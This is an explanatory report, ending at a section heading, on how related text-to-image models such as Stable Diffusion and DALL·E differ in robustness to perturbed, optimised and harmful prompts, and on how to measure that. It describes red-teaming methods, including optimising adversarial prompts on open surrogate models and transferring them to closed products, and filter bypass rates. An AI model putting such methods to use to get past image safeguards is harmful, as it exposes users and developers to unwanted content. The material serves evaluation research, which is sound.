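# How robustness to adversarial prompts differs between related text-to-image models and from one version to the next

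## Text-to-image generators and what makes two of them relatives

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Outsiders know Stable Diffusion best. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed it with computing power from another company, Stability AI. They released it in August 2022 with its weights, the numbers that a neural network acquires in training. Anyone with a decent graphics card could therefore run it, examine it or train it further, and many people did. Stability AI has since published several later versions. Other generators, such as Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E, run only on their owners' servers.

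An adversarial prompt is a prompt meant to make a text-to-image model fail, and a model is robust to the extent that it does not fail. A model can fail by producing the wrong picture for an innocent request, or by producing a picture that its developer did not want it to make at all, such as pornography or gore. In this report, a family is a group of models linked by inherited weights, components, training data or training recipe, or sometimes only by a product name. People who use these models want to know whether a new version or a cheaper copy is more or less robust than the one they have already tested.

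Comparing related models also makes it easier to explain a difference in robustness. Two unrelated generators differ in so many ways that a gap between their failure rates could have almost any cause, whereas two close relatives may differ in only one or two identifiable respects. This requires knowing what the two models have in common, and version numbers are a poor guide to that. Stable Diffusion 2.0 inherited much less from 1.5 than one would expect from the numbering, while 2.1 is 2.0 with some more training.

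### How a prompt becomes a picture

A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are either whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. It typically splits a misspelt word into different tokens from the correct spelling, so a typo that a human reader skips over can affect every later stage of image generation.

The tokens then enter the text encoder, a network that turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers) that also reflects the neighbouring words. These vectors steer image generation. Most versions of Stable Diffusion use an encoder of the CLIP type. OpenAI trained the original CLIP to give a picture and its caption similar vectors; OpenCLIP is an open counterpart. Newer generators often add T5, a language model that Google trained on text alone. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes its encoder as "fixed, pretrained", meaning that the company took an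 already trained encoder and left it unchanged while training the rest of the generator. Two generators with the same fixed encoder therefore turn a given prompt into the same vectors, if both take them from the same layer.

What follows is the work of the image backbone, the network that produces the image from noise, guided by the encoded prompt. (Some generators, including the original DALL·E of 2021, instead build the picture token by token, much as a language model writes.) Stable Diffusion does this in a compressed space. In training, an autoencoder shrinks each picture to a small grid of numbers $z_0$, the latent; the training program mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to give

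$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much picture and how much noise remain at level $t$. The backbone receives $z_t$, the level $t$ and the encoded caption $c$, and its training consists in making the error of its noise estimate small:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2.$$

For the 768-pixel checkpoint (saved state of the weights) of version 2.0, Stability AI used a variant training objective, the v-objective, in which the backbone predicts the mixture $\alpha_t\epsilon - \sigma_t z_0$ instead of the noise alone. The caption enters through cross-attention, in which each region of the latent draws on the token vectors relevant to it.

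To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, and the backbone removes its estimate of the noise in steps. Stability AI used 50 steps when it evaluated version 2.0. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. The same prompt with another seed gives another picture, so a careful comparison generates several pictures per prompt and reports a rate. In *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, Stability AI warns of greater variation between seeds and describes it as an intentional trade-off for a broader range of styles. A single picture per prompt is therefore a less reliable measurement for 3.5 than for a version whose pictures vary less.

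How closely the picture follows the prompt depends on a further setting, classifier-free guidance. For 10% of the training of the later 1.x checkpoints the developers left the caption out, so that the backbone can estimate the noise with a prompt and without one. At generation time the program exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)].$$

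Stability AI tested 2.0 at eight values of $w$ between 1.5 and 8. Users can also replace the empty prompt $\varnothing$ with a "negative prompt", a list of things to avoid. Both settings change the pictures without changing the weights, so two teams can run the same checkpoint and get different failure rates.

Finally, the image decoder, the second half of the autoencoder, expands the latent into pixels. In versions 1 and 2, a 512 by 512 pixel picture with three colour channels (786,432 numbers) corresponds to a 64 by 64 latent with four channels (16,384 numbers), a compression of 48 to 1. The GitHub repository *Stable Diffusion 3.5*, a copy of the reference code for the third generation, has a similar decoder with 16 channels.

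A product usually adds safeguards, which are protections outside the model's weights. A prompt filter refuses certain requests before generation starts, prompt rewriting replaces the user's words, and an image filter inspects the finished picture and may withhold it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with an image filter called the safety checker. It converts the picture into a CLIP vector and measures its similarity to a fixed list of unwanted concepts, each with a hand-set weight, according to a user's copy of the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* on Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models. The checker is not used to train the generator.

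Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* package includes a safety checker in its own folder, separate from the text encoder, but Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1* package has no safety checker. Anyone who runs both packages unmodified is therefore comparing a filtered 1.5 with an unfiltered 2.1, and will learn little about the weights of either.

### Perturbed prompts, optimised prompts and harmful requests

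A perturbed prompt is a prompt changed slightly without altering its meaning. For example, "a photograph of a red bicycle against a wall" might be misspelled as "a photograhp of a red bicylce against a wall" or reworded. A human illustrator would draw the same thing from either version. The model fails if the bicycle disappears, turns blue or becomes a motorcycle.

An optimised prompt is found by a program that repeatedly adds or replaces tokens, checks the model's response and keeps the changes that bring it closer to the intended failure. The resulting prompt may look like nonsense. For example, "a photograph of a red bicycle ovlem trisk pane" might produce a picture of a teapot because of the last three words, which are invented here to stand for tokens found by the search. The search is fastest when the program has access to the model's weights, because it can then calculate which token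 change would help most. Researchers who want to test a closed product therefore often run the search on an open model, called the surrogate model, and then try the resulting prompts on the product. Prompts that work on both are said to transfer. Kinship between the models matters a good deal here, because a prompt that exploits a quirk of one text encoder may also work on any other generator that uses the same encoder.

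Harmful requests are prompts for pictures that the developer does not want the model to make. They need no trickery and are often in plain words. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) assembled 1,334 prompts likely to produce such pictures: 500 from the message board 4chan, 404 from the prompt-sharing site Lexica, 30 built from templates, and 200 each from two research collections, I2P and DiffusionDB. Users had typed most of them. The 4chan prompts mostly name sexual content outright, while those from Lexica, I2P and DiffusionDB tend to use artistic styles that imply nudity. The team gave every prompt to Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL and generated ten pictures per prompt with each model, 40,020 in all. The share of unsafe pictures fell from each version to the next.

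These labels mix two questions, how someone arrived at the prompt and what failure it is meant to cause, and this causes confusion in the literature. Someone can search for a prompt that produces a teapot or one that produces a forbidden picture, and a harmful request can contain typos. "Adversarial robustness" in a paper's title may therefore mean that the model still draws a bicycle when the prompt for one is altered, or that it produces no pornography. A model that draws whatever anyone asks for, however they spell it, would do very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

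### Establishing what two models share

Evidence of a model's lineage can be found in its model card (a fact sheet that the developer publishes with the weights), release notes, list of files, and technical report, if there is one. "Resumed from" or "fine-tuned from" means that the model inherited weights from an earlier one, while "trained from scratch" means that it did not. The next details to check are the name of the text encoder, whether the developer kept it fixed during training, the data set, and any filter applied to the data.

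According to the developers' checkpoint history on Hugging Face, training of both Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 1.4 resumed from 1.2. PromptLayer's *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, a vendor's summary and therefore a weaker source, lists 1.2 as the starting point for 1.5 as well, with 595,000 further steps. If that is right, 1.5 is a sibling of 1.4, trained longer from the same parent, rather than a continuation of it. The developers' history lists 1.4 twice, once with 195,000 steps on one subset of the data and once with 225,000 steps on another. The first entry repeats the line for 1.3 word for word and looks like a copying error.

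All the 1.x models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned pictures that the German non-profit LAION gathered from the web. The developers' model card for version 1.1 on Hugging Face warns that the collection contains adult material and that the model is unfit for products "without additional safety mechanisms".

Version 2.0 did not continue this line. According to a copy of Stability AI's release notes on GitLink, a Chinese code-sharing site, its backbone has the same number of parameters (adjustable weights) as that of 1.5, but it uses a new text encoder and was trained from scratch. The two versions share a general design and a source of pictures, but no backbone weights. The company also filtered the pictures. Because at least three things changed in one release, users who noticed that 2.0 no longer imitated certain living artists could not tell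 which change was responsible. Many blamed the filter. Fortune (2022) reported that Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, attributed the lost artist styles to the way the new version encodes data, and only the drop in sexual content to the cleaning of the training set.

The filter relies on LAION's classifier, which gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, p_unsafe, for how likely it is to be pornographic. Whoever trains a model discards the pictures that score above a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. For 2.0 Stability AI chose 0.1, which it called conservative. The filter removed many harmless pictures too. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company conceded that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so that users had to work harder to get decent pictures of people. For 2.1, two weeks after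 2.0, the company loosened the filter and trained 2.0 further.

According to Microsoft's catalogue entry *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, the 768-pixel model was trained for 55,000 more steps at the old filter threshold of 0.1, then for 155,000 at 0.98, which removes only pictures that the classifier is nearly certain are unsafe. The threshold did rise from 0.1 to 0.98, as is often said, but most of the training of 2.1 used the stricter filter, so it should not be treated as a model trained entirely on data filtered at 0.98. If the steps that Stability AI lists for 2.0 are included (550,000 at 256 pixels, 850,000 at 512, then 150,000 and 140,000 for the 768-pixel checkpoint), the loosely filtered part is 155,000 of 1.9 million steps, about 8%. This figure is only a rough guide, because steps at different resolutions don't contribute equally to learning and late training can shape a model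 more than its length suggests.

There are also two models called 2.1. The smaller-format one, 2.1-base, continues from the 512-pixel checkpoint of 2.0 with 220,000 steps, all at 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. Those steps are nearly 14% of its training, by the same arithmetic. If a paper reports a result for "SD 2.1" without saying which model it used, the reader can't tell how much of the training was at 0.98, which is what makes the version interesting.

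The table lists the main versions. U-Net and MMDiT, two types of backbone, are explained below the table. The last column covers only adult content.

| Version | Release | Text encoder(s) | Backbone and parameters | Disclosed filtering of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | August 22, 2022 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | U-Net, 860 million | None |
| 1.5 | October 20, 2022 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | U-Net, 860 million | None |
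| 2.0 | November 24, 2022 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | U-Net, same size as 1.5 | LAION classifier, threshold 0.1 |
| 2.1 (768-pixel) | December 7, 2022 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | U-Net, same size as 1.5 | Threshold 0.1, then 0.98 |
| XL (base) | July 26, 2023 | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | U-Net, 2.6 billion | Not disclosed |
| 3 Medium | June 2024 | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG, T5-XXL | MMDiT, 2 billion | Detectors for explicit content, no threshold given |
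| 3.5 Large | October 22, 2024 | Same three as 3 | MMDiT, 8.1 billion | "Filtered" data, no details |
| 3.5 Medium | October 29, 2024 | Same three as 3 | MMDiT-X, 2.5 billion | "Filtered" data, no details |

A U-Net processes the latent at several resolutions in turn, and the encoded prompt influences it through cross-attention. The third generation's MMDiT (multimodal diffusion transformer) passes text and image through the same blocks, where each alters the other. XL also uses a U-Net and is three times the size of its predecessors.

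Stability AI disclosed less about how it filtered training data as its models got bigger. It published a numerical threshold for the second generation. For XL it neither mentioned a filter nor described the data, so Wu and colleagues, who found XL the safest of their three versions, could only speculate that a filter was the reason. The research paper on version 3, by Esser and colleagues (2024), mentions detectors for sexual content but gives no threshold. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, a card on the hosting service Replicate, describes the training data in about one sentence, which mentions synthetic data and filtered public data. This makes it hard to tell whether filtering explains a difference between 2.1 and 3.5, since only 2.1 has a published threshold.

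Secondary accounts fill such gaps with mistakes. Wu and colleagues write that the first Stable Diffusion was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and used a tokeniser from the language model BERT. The developers' own notes, in a copy on GitLink, specify the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder for all of version 1, and their model cards name LAION data. The description probably belongs to the research models that preceded Stable Diffusion. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open published models are, lists LAION-5B as the original training data of Stable Diffusion 3.5, though it describes the language as unclear. Stability AI's card for the model does not mention LAION. First-hand pages can also be ambiguous. The card for 3.5 Large names an "OpenCLIP-ViT/G" encoder, but OpenCLIP has both a "g" and a larger "bigG" size. The reference code shows that the model uses bigG.

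Developers' own model pages also disappear. Hugging Face users found that Stability AI's repositories for version 2 were gone, as had happened earlier with version 1.5, and only third-party copies remain. A copy may be exact, or someone may have converted it to another number format or replaced part of the model. A study that relies on a copy should identify the file by its checksum, a short code computed from its contents, because files with the same name can differ.

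### Kinds of kinship

By a model family, most people mean *successive versions*, but how much one version inherits from the last varies widely. Stable Diffusion 2.1 started from the weights of 2.0 and kept its encoder and architecture, whereas 2.0 kept only the architecture and data source of 1.5. Versions 3 and 3.5 use the same three encoders, but 3 Medium has 2 billion parameters, while 3.5 Medium has 2.5 billion and a revised architecture. The newer model therefore cannot simply be the older one with more training, although Stability AI may have reused parts of it.

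Comparing successive versions on the same prompts is also difficult because users adapt their prompts to the version they have. According to Stability AI, users had to find new ways of prompting 2.0, and many of the old prompts worked again in 2.1. Prompts that users refined on 1.5 are therefore not a fair test of 2.0, and some of the newer model's apparent fragility may reflect a need for different wording.

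*Fine-tuned copies* start from a parent's weights and continue training on a different, usually much smaller, dataset. Hobbyists have made versions of Stable Diffusion for Japanese animation, and researchers have made versions for medical images. DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model one particular subject, needs only five to ten pictures. The architecture normally stays the same, and often the encoder does too. Some recipes retrain the encoder, however, so the copy turns prompts into different vectors than its parent does. By this definition Stable Diffusion 2.1 is also a fine-tuned copy of 2.0, but a developer's update is meant to replace the parent, while a third party can make a copy for a purpose that the developer would dislike.

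*Distilled copies* are made to generate images faster. Developers train a student model to produce in a few steps what a finished model, the teacher, produces in many. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, for example, is distilled from 3.5 Large and needs four steps. A student often starts with the teacher's weights, but it learns from the teacher's behaviour, so it may reproduce that behaviour well on ordinary prompts and less well on unusual ones that rarely came up during distillation. Many distilled models also run without the usual guidance, so a comparison can't hold that setting constant.

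Some models *share only an encoder or training data*. FLUX.1, a generator from the German company Black Forest Labs, uses CLIP ViT-L and T5-XXL, two of the three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but the two models' backbones come from different companies. The models are therefore related when an optimised prompt exploits a shared encoder, but the shared encoders are little guide to which pictures each backbone has learnt to make. A shared data source is an even weaker link, because developers may filter the data differently. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 both drew on LAION-5B, but only 1.5 was trained on a large amount of its pornography.

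Some products share little more than a name, and DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 come close to that, as far as OpenAI's publications show. In DALL·E 2, one network predicts the CLIP vector of a fitting picture from the caption, a diffusion model turns the vector into a small picture, and further networks enlarge it. OpenAI's 2023 report on DALL·E 3 is mainly about training on long machine-written captions and expressly leaves out how the company built the model. It does disclose that DALL·E 3 works in the latent space of an autoencoder by Rombach and colleagues, the researchers behind Stable Diffusion. On the public record, DALL·E 3 therefore shares a component with a competitor's model but none with DALL·E 2. The two DALL·E versions are both diffusion models and may well share training data, but OpenAI has not published enough to say. In ChatGPT, a language model also rewrote the user's prompt before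 DALL·E 3 received it, so the two generators did not get the same prompt even when a user typed the same words into both products.

Newer open-weight families contain several of these relationships at once. Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, named as the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 on its model card, later founded Black Forest Labs with other former colleagues. In August 2024 they released FLUX.1, which has a 12-billion-parameter transformer backbone. The company kept the strongest version, "pro", on its servers and published two distilled copies, "dev" and "schnell". Outsiders therefore have the weights of the copies but can use "pro" only through a paid service, with whatever safeguards the company adds. FLUX.2 followed in November 2025, with a 32-billion-parameter backbone in its "dev" version. It replaced FLUX.1's text encoders, CLIP and T5, with a vision-language model (a language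 model that also takes pictures as input) from the French company Mistral. Stable Diffusion also changed its text encoder between versions 1.5 and 2.0, but the change from FLUX.1 to FLUX.2 was larger.

Qwen-Image, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2025, combines a 20-billion-parameter MMDiT backbone with a text encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, which is one of Alibaba's vision-language models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 also has an MMDiT backbone, but the two models share no text encoder. Encoders like Qwen2.5-VL come from general-purpose assistants, which are trained to follow instructions and sometimes to refuse them. Experiments are needed to determine whether this training affects the generated images, a question that did not arise for generators that used only CLIP.

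## Choosing which failure to count

If a new version of a generator interprets misspelt prompts better than the old one, it will more often draw what the user asked for, whether that is a bicycle or gore. Researchers will then find it more robust if they count correct pictures, but less robust if they count harmful ones.

Conversely, a version trained on strictly filtered images, as Stable Diffusion 2.0 was, may rarely produce nudity but do badly with an innocent prompt, such as one for a family at the beach.

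Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MMDT*, tested OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 for both kinds of failure. DALL·E 3 produced the right picture from altered harmless prompts more often than DALL·E 2 did, but it also produced a harmful picture more often when given harmful requests disguised as harmless ones (10.6% of the time, against 6.9% for DALL·E 2).

### Harmful pictures

For harmful requests, researchers usually report the unsafe generation rate, the share of generated pictures that a judge (a classifier, a vision-language model or a person) labels unsafe. If a product has a prompt filter, they may also report the bypass rate, the share of harmful prompts that the filter lets through. The unsafe rate depends on whether it is calculated per picture or per request. Suppose a filter lets through 50 of 100 harmful requests, and 20 of the 50 resulting pictures are unsafe. The rate is 40%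 per picture but 20% per request. If the company then tightens the filter so that it lets through 25 requests, and 10 of the resulting pictures are unsafe, the rate per request falls to 10% while the rate per picture stays at 40%. The rate per picture describes the model's weights, so it does not reflect the improvement in the product.

Neither rate distinguishes a model that has learnt to avoid harmful pictures from one that can't produce coherent pictures at all. A generator that returns a grey blur for every prompt has an unsafe generation rate of zero. Testing the same model on harmless prompts of similar difficulty helps to tell the two cases apart.

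### Unfaithful pictures

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, instead count it as a failure when they alter a harmless prompt and the picture no longer fits the original wording. They alter the prompt as a careless person might, with typos, look-alike characters or sound-alike spellings ("read ball" for "red ball").

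Several different figures can come out of such an experiment. Take $N$ ordinary prompts and a disturbed copy of each. Let $b_i$ be 1 if the picture for ordinary prompt $i$ shows what the prompt asks for, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the picture for the disturbed copy still shows what the *ordinary* prompt asks for. Then

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i b_i, \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i, \qquad D = A - R, \qquad F = \frac{\sum_i b_i(1-r_i)}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

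$A$ is the benign accuracy, $R$ the robust accuracy and $D$ the drop from $A$ to $R$. $F$ is the failure rate among prompts that the model handles correctly in their original form.

Robust accuracy ($R$) is what matters to a user, who wants the right picture despite a typo. But a low $R$ may mean either that the disturbance does a lot of damage or that the model could not draw the object even without it. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) face this problem in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*. They wrote a prompt for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories and had a program replace or add words while keeping the category noun. An attack succeeded if a CLIP classifier no longer recognised the category in the picture. They divided the successes by all 1,000 categories, which gave success rates of 91.1% for short prompts and 81.2% for long ones.

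Du and colleagues give no failure rate for the unchanged prompts, although Stable Diffusion surely draws some of the 1,000 categories badly and the classifier surely misreads some good pictures. Random changes of wording alone "succeeded" for 79.2% of the short prompts and 41.4% of the long ones, but an unknown share of those prompts would have failed without any change. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) handles this better by reporting a "base success rate" separately. It gives "a dragon guarding a treasure" as an example of a prompt that Stable Diffusion often gets wrong without an attack.

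Another problem with the numbers from Du and colleagues is that robust accuracy only makes sense if the disturbed prompt still asks for the same picture. This is safer to assume for a typo than for an added noun. When one of their disturbances changes "a photo of a bat" to "a photo of a bat and a ball", the model draws a baseball bat instead of the animal, as most human illustrators probably would.

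The drop in accuracy corrects for differences in benign accuracy, and it can reverse a ranking. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one classifier that falls from 80% to 75% under altered conditions and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust because its drop is smaller, even though it is right slightly less often under those conditions.

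But a model's accuracy can't fall far if it starts low. A model that draws 5% of ordinary prompts correctly can lose at most five points, however fragile it is. The human ratings in Gao and colleagues' study have a similar floor. Three people rated how well the pictures fitted the original prompt before and after the disturbance, and a prompt counted as broken if its rating fell by more than one point. (The team set aside prompts whose rating rose by more than one point.) Between 70% and 86% of prompts broke, depending on their source, the type of disturbance and the search method. A prompt whose picture starts with the lowest rating can't count as broken, but it stays in the denominator. If someone used this score to compare two versions of a generator, bad pictures would make the worse version look more robust than it is.

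The drop is also a net figure. If a disturbance spoils ten pictures and happens to repair five others, $D$ registers only five.

$F$ avoids both problems because it includes only prompts that the model got right at first. However, the better model gets more prompts right, including harder ones that it may only just manage, so the two models are tested on different prompts. Restricting the count to prompts that both models handle correctly removes this difference, but also discards the prompts on which the newer model has improved.

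The other weakness of $F$ is that it includes failures due to chance. Suppose a generator draws the right picture 80% of the time, whatever the prompt. If someone takes the prompts it got right and runs them again, unaltered, with new starting noise, one in five will fail. $F$ is then 20% even though no prompt has changed, while $D$ is about zero. Running the unaltered prompts a second time, or generating several pictures per prompt, would show how much of $F$ is due to chance.

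### Other things that go by the name of robustness

Vemishetty and Arora (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, asked several models, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 3.5 Large and 3.5 Large Turbo, for a simple geometric shape in a stated position. The models struggled, but the prompts contain no disturbance, so in this report's terms the test measures benign accuracy.

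*MetaLogic* (2025) gives a generator two logically equivalent prompts, such as ones that name the same two things in a different order, and compares the two pictures with each other rather than with a correct answer. DALL·E 3 and the "dev" version of Flux produced mismatched pictures for 54% of the pairs that differed only in order, and for 86% of those that used the distributive law. The test measures only consistency, so a generator that draws the same wrong picture twice passes.

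*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tests Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL on prompts that a program can alter by a limited number of characters. It scores each picture by its CLIP similarity to the original caption instead of marking it right or wrong. The average score can fall because every picture got slightly worse or because a few lost their subject altogether, which are different problems for a user.

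Even two studies that use the same formula may not be comparable, because they alter prompts differently. Gao and colleagues' program looks for the most influential word in a prompt, tries five alterations and keeps the most damaging one, so their rates are much worse than ordinary typos would produce. For language models, *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for altering prompts reproducibly, cites a finding that a single kind of alteration reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. It also warns that results can't be compared directly when researchers each write their own version of an alteration. There is little reason to expect text-to-image models to be less sensitive to these choices.

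### Separating robustness from general ability

Since better models tend to do better at everything, one would like to know how robust a model is *for its level of ability*. Taori and colleagues worked this out for image classifiers, of which they tested 204 in 213 conditions. They plotted accuracy under altered conditions against ordinary accuracy and fitted a curve $\beta$ to the models that had received no special treatment. In the notation above, the *effective robustness* of a model is

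$$\rho = R - \beta(A),$$

which is how far it lies above or below what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. A model on the curve has $\rho = 0$. For a model $f'$ that someone has made from $f$ with the aim of making it sturdier, they add the *relative robustness*,

$$\tau(f') = R(f') - R(f),$$

which is simply the change in robust accuracy.

Effective robustness and relative robustness can have opposite signs. On one test with neighbouring video frames, classifiers given adversarial training (training on deliberately disturbed images) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those built on the common ResNet50 design had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. These classifiers did better than their ordinary accuracy would suggest but were still wrong more often than the untreated model. Taori and colleagues therefore want a useful treatment to improve both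 figures.

Their larger finding is that many apparent gains in robustness disappear once one accounts for ordinary accuracy. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes the relation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data as a straight line across many data sets and model designs, after a logit transformation, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, of both. This finding concerns classifiers, and the line could look quite different for images generated from prompts. But ability can be mistaken for robustness in generators too, and DALL·E is a good place to look for this mistake.

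### DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 in the MMDT benchmark

Xu and colleagues explicitly compare the robustness of models from the same family. They built their prompts from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Each prompt tests whether the right object appears, whether it has the right attribute, such as colour, or whether two objects are in the right spatial relation. The attribute prompts partly reuse the collection's captions, while the others are short templates with objects filled in.

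The team then altered the prompts, sometimes with typos but mostly with strings of tokens that a search program had optimised on open surrogate models. They tested the other generators on only the 2,848 altered prompts that had made a surrogate fail. The team did not search for weaknesses in DALL·E itself, so the results measure resistance to prompts made for other models. They used an object detector to check objects and positions, and a vision-language model to check attributes through question answering.

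The table gives the results in per cent, with drops in percentage points.

| Task | Prompts | DALL·E 2 benign | DALL·E 2 robust | DALL·E 2 drop | DALL·E 3 benign | DALL·E 3 robust | DALL·E 3 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 681 | 80.76 | 76.95 | 3.81 | 90.01 | 85.02 | 4.99 |
| Attributes | 813 | 94.22 | 55.72 | 38.50 | 98.77 | 58.55 | 40.22 |
| Spatial relations | 1,354 | 31.83 | 26.00 | 5.83 | 65.29 | 51.18 | 14.11 |
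| All | 2,848 | 61.34 | 46.66 | 14.68 | 80.76 | 61.38 | 19.38 |

DALL·E 3 has the higher robust accuracy on every task, and overall it gains 14.7 points. Weighting the gain on each task by its number of prompts shows where this comes from:

$$\frac{681}{2848}\times 8.07 + \frac{813}{2848}\times 2.83 + \frac{1354}{2848}\times 25.18 \approx 1.9 + 0.8 + 12.0.$$

About 12 of the roughly 15 points come from spatial relations. The gain on attributes is about 23 prompts out of 813, which could easily be chance. If the three tasks counted equally, the overall gain would shrink to 12.0 points, with 8.4 of them from spatial relations. The weights depend on how many prompts in each task made the surrogates fail, not on how often people ask for one thing to the left of another.

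Xu and colleagues conclude that newer models in a family have both higher benign accuracy and better robustness. They cite the DALL·E pair and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4V, and add that in Amazon's Nova family the smaller Nova Lite did better than Nova Pro. But the GPT and Nova models in this comparison read images and answer questions about them, so only the DALL·E pair supports the conclusion for image generators.

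### How much of DALL·E 3's gain is robustness

DALL·E 3 is the better generator overall, leading DALL·E 2 by 19.4 points on undisturbed prompts and 14.7 on disturbed ones. Its score drops more than DALL·E 2's on every task when prompts are disturbed, though the difference is only a point or two for objects and attributes. By the measure that Taori and colleagues' example supports, DALL·E 2 would be more robust.

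DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 both keep 76% of their benign accuracy, so their proportional losses are almost the same. If DALL·E 3 had lost the same proportion as DALL·E 2 on each task, it would have reached 62.5% rather than 61.4%. General ability can therefore account for slightly more than the entire gain.

Xu and colleagues' published rates don't show which individual prompts failed, so $F$ remains unknown, but it has limits. At least the net drop must have come from prompts that the model originally got right, and at most all the failures did:

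$$\frac{A-R}{A} \;\le\; F \;\le\; \min\!\left(1, \frac{1-R}{A}\right).$$

This assumes that the benign rates refer to the undisturbed originals of the same prompts. The overall benign rates fit that assumption, because they follow from the same task sizes. Calculating the limits for each task and then combining them gives 24% to 54% for DALL·E 2 and 24% to 48% for DALL·E 3. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the newer model could be better or worse by this measure. The limits for attributes are much tighter, at 41% to 47% for DALL·E 2 and 41% to 42% for DALL·E 3. Disturbed prompts also did the most damage on attributes, and DALL·E 3 withstood them little better than DALL·E 2, if at all.

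The spatial task is harder to interpret. DALL·E 2 gets only 32% of the undisturbed prompts right, and some of these successes must be luck. A generator that draws both objects but places them at random will satisfy "to the left of" about half the time, and disturbing the prompt cannot impair an understanding of spatial relations that the generator never had. DALL·E 3's larger drop on this task may only reflect its higher starting score, so the table does not prove that DALL·E 3 is the more fragile model.

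One can also apply Taori and colleagues' method to the five other generators for which the benchmark gives both benign and robust accuracy. A straight line through their overall rates predicts a robust accuracy of 44.4% for DALL·E 2 and 64.9% for DALL·E 3, which puts their effective robustness at +2.3 and −3.6 points. With the logit transformation the figures are +2.0 and −4.5, so neither calculation favours the newer DALL·E. The evidence is thin because there are only five models, two of them are fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion, and DALL·E 3's benign accuracy is higher than that of any of the five. The disturbed prompts also came from surrogates related to some of the five, which may have lowered the line.

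In another part of the same benchmark, Xu and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless prompts in Shakespearean English or in unusual wording, and again kept only the rewrites that defeated open surrogate models. With Shakespearean prompts, DALL·E 2's average score fell from 51.6 to 30.5, while DALL·E 3's fell only from 71.7 to 59.3. With unusual wording the drops were closer, at 13.9 points for DALL·E 2 and 13.1 for DALL·E 3. The average combines three accuracies with a CLIP similarity score, so the points are not quite percentages of correct pictures. DALL·E 3 kept 81% to 83% of its original score on the rewritten prompts, and DALL·E 2 kept 59% to 72%.

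Here the newer model has the higher score, the smaller drop and the smaller proportional loss, so its advantage does look like robustness. A likely reason is that a generator that handles language better can interpret Shakespearean English, whereas an optimised string of tokens has no meaning to interpret. The image model may not account for the whole advantage. If OpenAI's service rewrote the prompts, as ChatGPT did for DALL·E 3, it could have turned the Shakespearean English back into plain instructions before the image model received them.

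## Testing whether related models fail on the same prompts

DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 keep the same share of their accuracy on MMDT's disturbed prompts, but they may not fail on the same prompts. Two models that each fail on 30% of a test set may have all their failures in common, or none. The overlap matters to anyone who has collected prompts that break one version of a generator and wants to know whether they will also break the next. It also helps explain failures. Two versions can fail equally often for unrelated reasons, but if the same meaningless string of tokens makes both fail, they probably share the component that mishandles it.

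### Overlap beyond chance

Suppose, to invent an example, that model A fails on 300 of 1,000 altered prompts and model B on 250. If the two sets of failures had nothing to do with each other, the number of prompts that defeat both would be about

$$1000 \times \frac{300}{1000} \times \frac{250}{1000} = 75.$$

The number of failures shared by chance would vary around 75 with a standard deviation of 6.3, so anything from about 63 to 87 would be unremarkable. If the researchers count 180 shared failures, the overlap is $(180-75)/(250-75) = 60\%$ of the way from chance to the maximum, which is 250 because B has only 250 failures.

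A and B may share failures for reasons other than kinship, because some prompts are hard for every generator. The researchers therefore need to compare A with an unrelated model, C, that fails about as often as B. If C also fails on 250 prompts and shares 150 of those failures with A, that is 75 more than chance would produce. A and B share 105 more than chance would produce, so kinship could account for only the remaining 30. C's failure rate has to be similar to B's because a very poor model that fails on 900 prompts would share about 270 failures with A by chance alone.

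As with $F$, it also helps to count only prompts whose original versions all the models draw correctly. Testers should rerun A on its 300 failed prompts with new starting noise. If only 240 fail a second time, even an exact copy of A would share no more than about 240 failures, so B's 180 is about 75% of the achievable overlap rather than 60%.

### The transfer matrix

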